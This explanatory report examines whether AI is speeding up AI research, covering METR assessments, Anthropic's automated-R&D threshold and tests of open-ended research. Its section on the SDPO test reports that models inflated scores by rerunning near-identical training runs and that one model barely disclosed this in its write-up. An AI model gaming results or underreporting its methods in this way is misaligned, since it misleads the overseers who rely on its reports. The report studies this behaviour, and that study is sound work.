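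Counting code doesn't show how much AI speeds up research. Kwa, also at METR, considers a case where coding was half of the work and the other half can't go any faster. Even instant coding could then only double the output, so if the amount of code more than doubled, that would suggest AI was speeding up other work too. However, when code takes little effort to write, a team can also test more ideas without finding more good ones, and the amount of code would then rise much more than the amount of progress.

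The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance is needed to explain the change. A November 2026 comment in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) points out that the slope for OpenAI's models similarly doubled in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, when AI agents weren't good enough to have caused it. The slope for Anthropic's models doubled only in late 2025, a change visible in the public ECI. Anthropic may just have started large-scale training for reasoning later than OpenAI.

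This is a serious alternative, and METR accepts part of it. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause later. Most of its reasons for the second claim are redacted, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust its judgment. METR had access that nostalgebraist lacked, which is a good reason to give its view more weight.

### The AI research threshold

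Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this acceleration. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI and not to more computing power.

Earlier assessments relied more on surveying staff. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for this, citing the survey's small sample and wording. METR also thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could replace researchers. A threshold based on the pace of progress addresses that second problem because it can apply while people still do essential parts of the work.

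In September, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5.5 was far from being able to replace its researchers, and that its internal measures didn't show a sustained doubling due to AI. By early November, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, because of the progress it expected from future models rather than the progress it had observed from current ones.

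The change came within seven weeks, but AI didn't necessarily become much better at research in that time. Anthropic's measured ratio had been rising toward 2, and its interval included 2, so the observed data couldn't clearly show whether the ratio was above or below 2. Allowing a forecast to trigger the threshold avoids waiting for a clear benchmark result that may never come. It also makes the decision hard for outsiders to check, at least until the future models exist.

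The threshold may also have applied sooner. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold concerns the speed of development, not what the resulting models would do.

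### Tests of open-ended research

So far, models working alone do badly at research when nobody has told them exactly what to optimize. One might expect them to do well if AI has made research much faster.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a new training method. The test compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, implement them and analyze the results.

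On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and after adjusting for time, the part that counted achieved only 15%. The model also seemed to have copied it from earlier work. According to Owen's full report (2026), Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, which amounts to no real improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average, even though nothing has improved. Claude Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet barely mentioned them in its write-up. A company using such agents would have to have people check every result, which would reduce the time saved.

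GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. They did better but still didn't match it, so having the idea is only part of the difficulty. The comparison is somewhat harsh because SDPO is a published success, and most human teams with the same budget might also have failed to find anything as good. With only one target method, the test can't show how models would do on other research problems.

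*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a test in which agents worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, with thousands of dollars of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' own authors graded the results and rejected both. Two cases are very few, though Epoch AI's study showed the same pattern of competent engineering and poor research.

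METR includes tests of judgment when it examines new models. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which tests reasoning about conceptual arguments that people have rated. It also used a task that is easier to score, a competition to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. These tests supplemented information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

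In its later review of Claude Opus 5.5, METR asked whether using the new model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Testing the model mainly provides evidence about the first question. Answering the second requires company data, because older models did the work during that period.

By November, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they had tested on coding and optimization. Models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but nobody can measure that pace very precisely because graders may disagree about which of two research reports is better.

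*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests judgment by asking a model to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The score is how often the model agrees with experts. The best model agreed on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for that model runs from about 50% to 70%, so it may have done little better than guessing. In a November rerun, two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

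GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the two leading models on the ECI, so its general capability would have been a very poor guide to this result. The test is small and the experts' choices aren't necessarily right, but it suggests that models' ability to choose what to work on has not improved nearly as fast as their programming.

### What the two readings predict

Epoch AI found a similar divide in its April analysis, with faster progress on three measures but not on WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each trend and checked which one best predicted the later scores. Epoch AI describes the three measures as concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check solutions in these fields, so developers can train models on huge numbers of problems without paying people to grade the answers.

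WeirdML also involves programming, but models get only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike in recent training. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

One interpretation is that checkable tasks make models look closer to automating research than they are. Developers improve what they can measure, and the remaining work, such as choosing problems and noticing wrong results, takes up a growing share of people's time. If so, the AECI should keep rising while models continue to do badly on tests like *TASTE*. The pace of progress should also level off, because speeding up solved parts of the job saves less and less time.

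Naam presents some evidence that the length of the tasks AI could reliably do inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from benchmarks implied. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, which may be further ahead.

The other interpretation is that a general acceleration shows up first in programming and mathematics. AI research consists largely of programming and experiments with measurable results, so faster work there could produce better models even if AI never chooses a research direction. Those models would then improve at judgment too. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra thinks the effect could compound, with each generation of models speeding up work on the next.

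On this view, the AECI slope should keep getting steeper, and scores on open-ended research should start rising within a few model generations. Under nostalgebraist's explanation, the slope should stay at its new level, as it did for OpenAI's models after 2024. Another year of data might distinguish the two explanations, unless Anthropic's benchmarks saturate first.

The evidence for faster progress on checkable tasks is fairly strong, and METR's access makes AI assistance a likely cause. There is much less reason to think judgment has also sped up. Epoch AI plans to repeat its test with other methods. This would be most useful if the target papers were too recent for the models to have seen.
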